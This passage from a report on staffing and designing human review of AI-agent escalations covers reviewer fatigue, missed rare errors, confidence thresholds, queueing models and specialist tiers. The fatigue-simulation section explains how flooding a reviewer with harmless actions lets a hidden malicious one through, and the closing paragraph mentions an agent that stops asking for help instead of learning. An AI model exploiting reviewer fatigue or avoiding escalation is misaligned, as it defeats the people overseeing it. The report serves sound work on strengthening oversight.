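Few of them had skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these they missed what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

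Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be the time it took to fix the code, so the figures don't prove that longer review finds more defects. If every silent-defect task had taken 10.8 minutes, the total time on them would have been 39% higher, which gives a rough idea of how much work can be missing from a log of handling times when reviewers stop too early.

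Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate is a poor guide to real projects. The participants also knew that nothing depended on the code, and several said they would check more carefully if something did.

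Reviewing can be tiring even when the agent has made no mistake. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's measured workload when they were trying to understand code. It attributes the increase to the added task of comparing the AI's output with one's own understanding. The extra workload was about the same for short and long code. If it translates into time, it would add a similar amount to every case, making hard cases less dominant. In the running example, adding one minute to each of the 3,000 cases would add 50 hours and reduce the 30 four-hour cases' share of the total time from 55% to 45%.

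### Why people miss rare errors

A third of the tasks in the coding study contained a silent defect. Reviewers of a good agent would see serious errors much less often, and laboratory research suggests they would miss a larger share of those errors.

Wolfe and colleagues established this effect in an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that training doesn't remove it, since radiologists and airport security staff show it too.

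Easy escalations therefore take up reviewers' time and also make them more likely to miss serious errors. Suppose 30 cases a week contain a serious error. If an organisation escalated only 60 cases, including those 30, reviewers with the laboratory miss rates would overlook about two errors. If it escalated 3,000 cases to be safe, they would overlook nine. Code review is very different from searching an image, so the real numbers could be quite different. But reviewers of AI output often have to look for rare problems. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of its permission prompts, so dangerous prompts were probably rare.

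Extra staff time may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Planting flaws to test reviewers, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, might have a similar effect, though reviewers would also need time to check the planted flaws.

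One reason slower responses didn't help could be that people weren't thinking about the task. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. The coding study hints at something similar. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may not replicate in a larger study.

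Sorting examinations by risk, as in MASAI, should make cancers more common among those marked high-risk and rarer among the others. In Germany, the AI group had one confirmed cancer for every 7,700 examinations tagged normal. A radiologist who read only examinations tagged normal would probably find it very hard to stay alert.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 simulation that put the safest escalation rate below 100%, adds fatigue. Software gives each of 125 proposed agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. It allows the rest, including any dangerous ones. The person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds a capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one is

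1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
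| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The software itself lets dangerous actions through when it escalates too little, but if it escalates too much, harmless requests exhaust the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

The simulation doesn't measure fatigue, because the author chose the rate at which reviewers tire and says that the peak follows from that choice. The percentages shouldn't guide policy either, because the author deliberately picked difficult actions and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. With real agents, most requests are harmless.

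The result also depends on the order of review. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they review, while an action that never reaches the reviewer is never caught. Extra escalations can therefore reduce safety only if they are reviewed before more dangerous ones. If the reviewer always took the riskiest action first, escalating more would never reduce safety. But reviewers need a backlog to sort actions by risk, so this wouldn't work for someone who approves an agent's steps as they come up.

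Two more of the model's assumptions matter for staffing. The reviewer never recovers from fatigue, even with breaks or overnight rest, and every review is equally tiring, whether it takes two seconds or an afternoon. If long cases are more tiring, a few hard ones could use up most of the reviewer's attention as well as their time, but the model can't represent that.

The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. A fault that makes an agent ask needless questions could have the same effect without any attacker.

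### Two systems with nearly the same accuracy

Escalating fewer cases is safe only if the agent can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The comparison of two systems with the same 76% reliability target comes from Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested it on the other half. Answers below the threshold went to a person, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. Thus

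reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × 0.9

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted without review, per 100 cases | 13.3 | 11.4 |

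The last row follows from the formula. Sonnet 5's confidence was the better predictor of its own errors, so more of its cases could go unreviewed while fewer wrong answers got through. With 100,000 tasks a week and 2 minutes per review, the difference in review rates would come to 320 hours of review a week.

Both systems ended up well above the target, partly because the researchers aimed five points above it to allow for error in the estimates. Systems also tend to repeat the same few confidence levels, which limits the choice of thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and had better-informed confidence, but it needed review of 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore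 recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. A ten-point gap at a single target could partly reflect where the thresholds fell.

If reviewers are assumed to be right 90% of the time, no amount of review can raise reliability above 90%. When the target was 85% reliability, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases.

Nobody reviewed the cases in this comparison, and the calculation assigns every review the same cost. The researchers acknowledge that the cases a system is unsure about may be harder for people too. If so, reviewers would take longer than average on those cases and make more mistakes, and a system whose confidence identified hard cases well would reduce review hours by a smaller percentage than it reduced the number of reviews.

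### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Sending reviewers fewer easy cases helps them stay attentive, but it also leaves more of the agent's work unchecked. This was less of a problem in MASAI because a radiologist read every examination at least once, whereas no one reviews a typical agent's unflagged work.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates a compromise for food-assistance payments, in which caseworkers check the AI's flags and also give some unflagged cases an ordinary review. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 25 jurisdictions would reach their target for payment errors with the combined method and 17 with AI flags alone. If it flagged all of them, these numbers would rise only to 27 and 21. A weakness of the combined method is that flagged cases don't also get an ordinary review, so if a caseworker checks a flag but fails to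 correct the error, the error stays and the time spent checking is wasted.

Unflagged errors can take more time to correct than escalations take to review. At Sonnet 5's rates in the medical comparison, an organisation with 100,000 tasks a week would review 29,600, which would take 987 hours at 2 minutes each. It would also accept 11,400 wrong answers without review. If each of those later took 10 minutes to correct, the corrections would take 1,900 hours, and a log of escalations would include none of that time.

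## Setting a review budget and deciding what to escalate

Handling times differ so much between kinds of work that an organisation can't base its review budget on figures from radiology or robotaxi fleets, so it has to time its own reviewers. The wide version of the running example shows what it might find. Reviewers handle 3,000 escalated cases a week, with a median of 2 minutes per case, a mean of 14.8 minutes and a total of 739 hours.

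### Timing every case, finished or not

For each case, the log should show when each period of work started and ended, what kind of case it was, and whether anyone finished it. A case should keep the same number when it passes to another person and when someone repairs the work later.

Leaving out unfinished cases can make the estimated mean review time much too low. Suppose the true mean is 14.8 minutes, but reviewers stop work on any case that reaches an hour. Averaging only the finished cases gives 5.9 minutes, and counting each stopped case as 60 minutes still gives only 8.3. The estimate is also too low without a time limit, because the cases still open when a manager downloads the log are mostly long ones.

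Statisticians call a stopped case "censored", meaning that its length is at least 60 minutes but otherwise unknown. Methods from medical trials, where some patients outlive the study, can use such cases to estimate the curve up to the limit. The log contains no data beyond the limit, so the organisation has to let reviewers continue some of the stopped cases. Finishing a random one in five would take about 65 hours a week. After ten weeks, reviewers would have finished about 270 cases, enough to estimate the average remaining time (2.4 hours) with a standard error of about half an hour. That is a lot of work for a measurement, but someone might have had to finish many of those cases anyway.

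### From the mean to a budget

The budget starts from the mean, because a budget based on the median would allow only 100 hours. The next step is to remove the longest cases and see how much the total falls. In an average week, the three longest cases take about 102 hours (14% of the total) in the wide version and 3 hours (2%) in the narrow version.

A manager who finds that three cases make that much difference should check them for mistakes, such as a timer left running overnight, and then put the genuine ones back, since the test doesn't justify a lower budget. The test shows that the total will vary, in this example by about 100 hours from one week to another, and it identifies three cases worth reading closely. Halving their length would have saved about 51 hours, three times as much as eliminating the 1,500 shortest cases.

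Handling time for escalated cases is only part of the bill. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, considers companies that use agents to review projects for security, legal and technical problems, and sets out a fuller account:

human hours = cases × (share escalated × hours per escalated case + share not escalated × checking hours per other case + extra rework per case) + upkeep

Upkeep includes maintaining the agents' rules, tests and connections to other systems. The wide version of the account follows, with hypothetical figures for the added items.

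| Item | Assumption | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 3,000 at a mean of 14.8 minutes | 739 |
| Random checks | 1% of the other 97,000 tasks, at 2 minutes each | 32 |
| Rework | 1 in 1,000 of the other tasks goes wrong and takes 30 minutes to fix | 49 |
| Upkeep | One full-time person | 40 |
| Total | | 860 |

The added items can determine whether agents save labour at all. In one of Canale's examples, 140 full-time staff review cases by hand, and agents then take over all but 23% of the cases. The remaining cases used to take 47% of the hours. The organisation now needs between 44 and 169 staff, depending on how much effort those cases now require and how much checking, rework and upkeep the agents add. Canale chose these inputs for illustration.

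The manager should budget for spare reviewers separately, because the number needed depends on how long cases can wait. Before calculating that number, the manager should check that the team can keep up with the work, which here takes at least 19 people. *Queue & AI* points out that AI can help an overloaded team catch up only if it brings the average human time per task below the time the team has available for each task.

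With 24 reviewers on duty, the team has 960 hours a week and about 221 to spare, enough to cover a week roughly two standard deviations busier than average. Reviewers can put off random checks and upkeep until they have time between cases, so the extra 72 hours may not require more staff.

To handle surges, an organisation needs a plan for bringing in other staff more than it needs extra permanent reviewers. When 1,000 two-minute requests arrived together in the earlier example, the 24 reviewers needed about six hours to catch up. If the organisation could call on 20 other employees trained to answer such requests, catching up would take about 1.3 hours. The budget would have to cover their training and an occasional drill, which cost far less than 20 more reviewers.

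### Where the other 323 hours go

A manager looking for savings might consider the one-hour limit described earlier, which cuts the wide version's total to about 416 hours. The limit affects only 4.5% of cases, about 134 a week, which would otherwise take 456 hours to review. Reviewers still spend an hour on each of these cases, so the limit removes about 323 hours.

Whether the organisation saves those hours depends on what happens to the unfinished cases.

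| After 60 minutes | Total hours per week |
|---|---|
| Nobody continues with the case | 416 |
| A specialist continues half of the cases after reading the notes for 10 minutes | 589 |
| A specialist continues every case after reading the notes for 10 minutes | 761 |
| A specialist starts every case again from the beginning | 873 |

The first row is acceptable only if the agent can safely leave the task undone or the organisation can refuse the request. For example, an agent that proposes deleting old files can keep them instead, but an insurer can't drop a disputed claim just because a reviewer ran out of time.

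So a time limit can make reviewers abandon the cases that matter most, since some cases are long because a lot depends on them and the reviewer is being careful. The obvious remedy is to have someone decide, when a case reaches the limit, whether to go on. That decision should depend on the time still to come, which averages 2.4 hours, and not on the hour already spent, which nobody can get back. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, going on costs about $145, so it makes sense when finishing the case would prevent a larger loss than that. A doubtful drug dose would easily justify the expense, but a $50 refund wouldn't. A senior reviewer who spent two minutes on each decision would need less than five hours a week for all 134.

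### When to escalate

The same comparison applies before a case reaches anyone. Suppose an agent has an answer that is wrong with probability p, and a wrong answer would cause a loss of H. A reviewer would catch the error with probability r. Reviewing the case costs C in staff time and D in delay, both to this case and to others. Then

expected cost of accepting the answer = p × H

expected cost of escalating = p × (1 − r) × H + C + D

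Escalating is cheaper when

p × r × H > C + D

In words, the organisation should escalate when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss a reviewer would prevent, exceeds the full cost of review. (This ignores the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct answer, which would add to the cost of escalating.)

Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute and would prevent a loss of $200 (r × H) whenever the agent is wrong. Ignoring delay, a case that takes 2 minutes to review is worth escalating if the agent has more than a 1% chance of error. If review times for a kind of case have a median of 2 minutes but a mean of 14.8 minutes, the threshold for that kind is 7.4%. An organisation that used the median would also escalate cases with a 1% to 7.4% chance of error, for which review costs more on average than it saves.

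A four-hour review costs $240, so it isn't worthwhile even if the agent is certainly wrong. But the agent shouldn't go ahead with an answer that is certainly wrong either. The rule compares only reviewing the answer and letting the agent go ahead. For hard cases with modest stakes, the best choice may be to stop and leave the task undone.

Delay can raise the threshold substantially. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the cost of clearing a queue. The formula implies that, when no more cases are arriving, adding one behind b others adds b + 1 average handling times of waiting. Suppose a reviewer finishes a case every 2 minutes on average and each waiting agent costs 10 cents a minute. With nine cases in the queue, one more adds 20 minutes of waiting, or $2, and the threshold for the two-minute case rises from 1% to 2%. With 99 in the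 queue, one more adds $20, and the threshold rises to 11%.

If more cases keep arriving, a delay adds more total waiting, because the new cases have to wait too. In the shared queue of 24 reviewers, however, someone is free about five-sixths of the time, so D is usually small and the decision depends on staff time.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of losses. In its simulated approvals, *Oversight Has a Capacity* sets the loss from allowing an action that should have been blocked at 50 times the loss from a needless escalation. At that ratio, a 2% chance that an action should be blocked is enough to justify escalating it. On the difficult test actions, the policy with the lowest loss was to escalate almost everything, before accounting for the reviewer's fatigue. The author acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have given a different answer.

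People may also disagree about what counts as an error. A language model labelled the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labelled 45 safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Real reviewers might agree more, but an organisation should probably settle its view of the risks before using software to estimate them.

### Research on deferring to busy people

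Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer". Much of the early work gave every human review a fixed cost, as if another reviewer were always available. More recent models include a queue of cases waiting for review.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social platform where software decides whether to keep each post, remove it or send it to a person. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds and send people only the posts whose estimated harm falls between them. This sends too many posts to review when reviewers are busy and too few when they are free. It can also waste reviewers' time on borderline posts when reviewing another type of post, whose harm varies more, would be more useful.

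In their method, the software first estimates the loss it would cause by deciding alone, over the whole time people will see the post. It sends the post to review if that loss, multiplied by a constant, is at least the number of similar posts already waiting, so the loss must be larger when the queue is longer.

Reviewers then take the type of post for which the number waiting multiplied by the review speed is highest. This rule puts slow cases at a disadvantage. If a video takes ten times as long to review as a text post, reviewers turn to videos only when more than ten times as many videos as text posts are waiting. The rule keeps the overall queue short, but a team that used it to oversee agents might leave a dangerous and difficult case waiting behind dozens of trivial ones unless it gave that case extra weight.

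In Wang and Rachev's model, reviewers' time becomes more valuable as the backlog grows. The best policy is therefore to escalate less as the queue grows and more as the agent becomes less reliable. If volume and unreliability are together high enough, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly, so the organisation has to add reviewers or give its agents less work. The model assumes exponential handling times, which have a light tail, so for agents the exact limit probably matters less than the warning that one exists.

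Saketos and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the software's accuracy is known in advance. The software has to estimate it from expert reviews, which happen only after a case reaches the front of the queue. If the first few reviews happen to go well, the software may start accepting every answer of that kind and never get the further reviews that would correct its estimate. Their method therefore starts from a deliberately low estimate of accuracy and sends unfamiliar kinds of case to experts until enough reviews have come back.

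They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions answered by Qwen language models. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts couldn't clear each case before the next arrived, and none otherwise. They assumed that experts are always right and that no kind of case takes longer than another, so their results can't show what to do with hard cases.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) gives a simpler rule for services that people get only when software flags them. The software should flag just enough people to fill the service's capacity on average. This rule would cause problems for review because 3,000 cases may take 640 hours one week and 840 the next. A team that filled its capacity exactly would never have time to clear the backlog from a bad week.

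None of these models combines an escalation rule with heavy-tailed handling times. An organisation could adapt them by giving each kind of case its own mean handling time in C and D, but nobody seems to have tested how well that works for agents.

### Tiers and specialists

Once a case reaches a person, the organisation still has to decide who should work on it. Most large services use tiers. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a cheaper first level handles simple requests and refers complex ones to specialists. Waymo's remote operators work in much the same way. In the standard model, from *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003), the first level can attempt any case but is less likely to succeed as cases get more complex.

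If the first tier in the wide version escalates every case still unresolved after an hour, specialists take on the remaining 323 hours of work a week. With the same square-root margin as before, the organisation would need 15 first-tier reviewers and 12 specialists, three more people than the 24 in a single pool. The specialists would be idle for about a third of their time.

The main objection to a reserved team is that specialists sit idle. The organisation could employ nine instead of twelve, which would bring the total back to 24. But a hard case would then wait about ten hours for a specialist instead of about half an hour, by the rough approximation used earlier for shared queues. That may be fine if the agent can stop safely overnight. If it can't, the idle time is needed to keep answers quick, and specialists can use much of it for random checks, writing instructions or short cases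 they can put aside. The result by Li and colleagues on reserving a server for the largest job gives some support for keeping at least one person free for long cases, provided the rest of the team can handle everything else.

Specialists may also get more referrals when everyone is busy. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes studied a maternity unit where midwives could refer mothers to physicians (*Gatekeepers at Work*). When midwives had more patients each, they gave fewer epidurals to mothers with simple needs and referred more of those with complex needs. If agent reviewers behave the same way, specialists' workload will rise with the first tier's, and a budget that treats the two as independent will be too small. A manager can check this by comparing referral rates in busy and quiet hours.

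There is some evidence that passing a case on late makes it harder. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI agent answered customers while a worker supervised, and 65% of its 11,069 chats ended up with the worker. The researchers compared those chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

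| Reason the worker took over | Share of the AI's chats | Change in chat duration |
|---|---|---|
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +9.5% |
| Software detected a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | +19.1% |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +40.8% |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −64.6% |

Frustrated customers usually came to the worker late in the chat. They rated the service almost one point lower out of five than similar customers did, and more of them had to contact the company again. Workers also seemed to put less effort into these chats and sent fewer messages. The experiment assigned workers at random, but not takeovers, so the chats that went wrong may have been harder to begin with. Duration is also an imperfect measure of labour, because it includes the AI's part of the chat and workers typically had about three chats open at once.

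Even so, the result affects Canale's accounting. If people keep a fifth of the cases, and those cases used to take twice the average time, people still work 40% of the original hours. If taking over from an agent makes each case take 50% longer, that rises to 60%. The increases at Alibaba were smaller, averaging about 20%. For software agents, this is a reason to set a short time limit on first-tier review and to let reviewers escalate a case as soon as they recognise it as hard.

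Wang and colleagues suggest that specialised supervisors might step in earlier but would spend all day with angry customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary work. At Alibaba, supervisors also handled their own chats, and those chats became slightly faster and got slightly better ratings. The experiment had no specialised team, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

The first tier can also be software. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends putting a stronger model between a cheap screening model and the human reviewers, who would otherwise have to handle every false alarm. An extra tier doesn't always save money, though. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), a fast model screened requests before a language model reviewed them. Each screening cost 20% as much as a review, so the fast model had to settle more than 20% of requests to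 lower the total cost. It settled only about 15%, and the two tiers cost 4.7% more than the language model alone.

The calculation is very different when the reviewers are human. The language model in that study cost $72 per million requests, while a single two-minute human review at $1 a minute costs $2. Even if an agent's long log made screening a thousand times as expensive, the screen would pay for itself by settling only about 4% of cases without human review. The greater risk is that it wrongly settles some hard cases.

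### Batches and safe stops

Batching, or answering similar requests together, is most valuable in a surge, as when Waymo marks a whole area as blacked out, but it can also help with hard cases that recur. Suppose the 30 four-hour cases in the invented split are five problems that each occur six times. If reviewers solve each problem once and take ten minutes to confirm that the answer fits each repeat, the work falls from 120 hours to about 24, though batching saves nothing if all 30 cases are different.

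The risk is that one wrong answer now affects six cases instead of one. A reviewer can reduce this risk by independently working through a second case from the batch before applying the answer to the rest. For the five problems, that would add about 19 hours, bringing the total to only about 43. If the agent's actions are reversible, it may be enough to apply the answer to a few cases first and check the results.

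A safe stop lowers the cost of waiting, even though it doesn't shorten the hard case itself. This lowers D in the escalation rule, so the organisation can escalate more cases with the same staff, and the smaller team of nine specialists becomes more reasonable. A refusal also eliminates the remaining labour, but leaves the task undone.

Stopping can itself cause harm, as when robotaxis blocked intersections in San Francisco. A software agent might stop halfway through moving customer records, leaving them split between two places. Designers can avoid some of this harm by choosing stopping points in advance that come before an irreversible step, not during one. They can also set a deadline after which the agent undoes its work and releases anything it has locked. For the few tasks with no safe stopping point, a reviewer should be available before the agent starts.

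### Random checks and solved cases

All of these designs depend on somebody noticing that a case is hard. Random checks can find hard cases that nobody flagged. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), a system for handling appeals against health insurers' decisions puts clear cases in a queue, where people check 10% of them, and holds the rest for review. The system classed five of eleven test cases as clear. In the running example, checking 10% of the unflagged tasks at 2 minutes each would take 323 hours a week, as many as the time limit removed, so the budget above allows for checking only 1%.

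Checking 1% of unflagged tasks catches almost no errors directly. If one unflagged task in 1,000 is wrong, the checks will include about one of the week's 97 errors. A small sample can also reveal little about how well reviewers detect errors. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

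The checks are still worth doing because they show how often the agent is wrong when it doesn't ask for help, and the escalation rule depends on that rate. An organisation can make them more informative by sampling risky kinds of task more heavily and reweighting the results. When a check turns up an error, reviewers can search other tasks of the same kind and may find many more errors.

Without such checks, software can go indefinitely without data on some types of case. In an example by Lykouris and Weng, a platform has text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. Text posts stay visible for much longer, so the queue for text is always longer and reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. The software therefore has no data on videos and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng propose a second queue for posts whose type the software is still uncertain about. Reviewers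 always take from it first, but it holds only one post at a time, so it can't use up the whole team's time. As the software learns, fewer posts need to enter it.

Feeding solved cases back to the agent, through training or written instructions, is the only one of these designs that could make hard cases less common. It works best for problems that recur. If Koopman is right that many surprises hardly ever recur, fixing each one will reduce the number of hard cases only slowly.

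The fixes also need upkeep. In another of Canale's examples, agents assist with a type of review that comes up five times a month, and supporting the agents takes 66 hours a month. Including that support, the five reviews take 174 hours, compared with 120 by hand. With 95 reviews a month and the same support, the agents save 7% of the hours. For a problem that comes up twice a year, keeping good notes and having a person solve it again may take less work.

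Solved cases are also a biased sample. Most are cases the agent chose to escalate, and the hardest arrive last because they take longest to finish. An agent that learns only from solved cases could get better at the kinds it already escalates while repeating mistakes it doesn't notice. Adding the results of random checks to the training data would correct some of this bias. The organisation should also set aside some solved cases for testing, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agent has learned to handle a hard case or has merely stopped asking for help with it.
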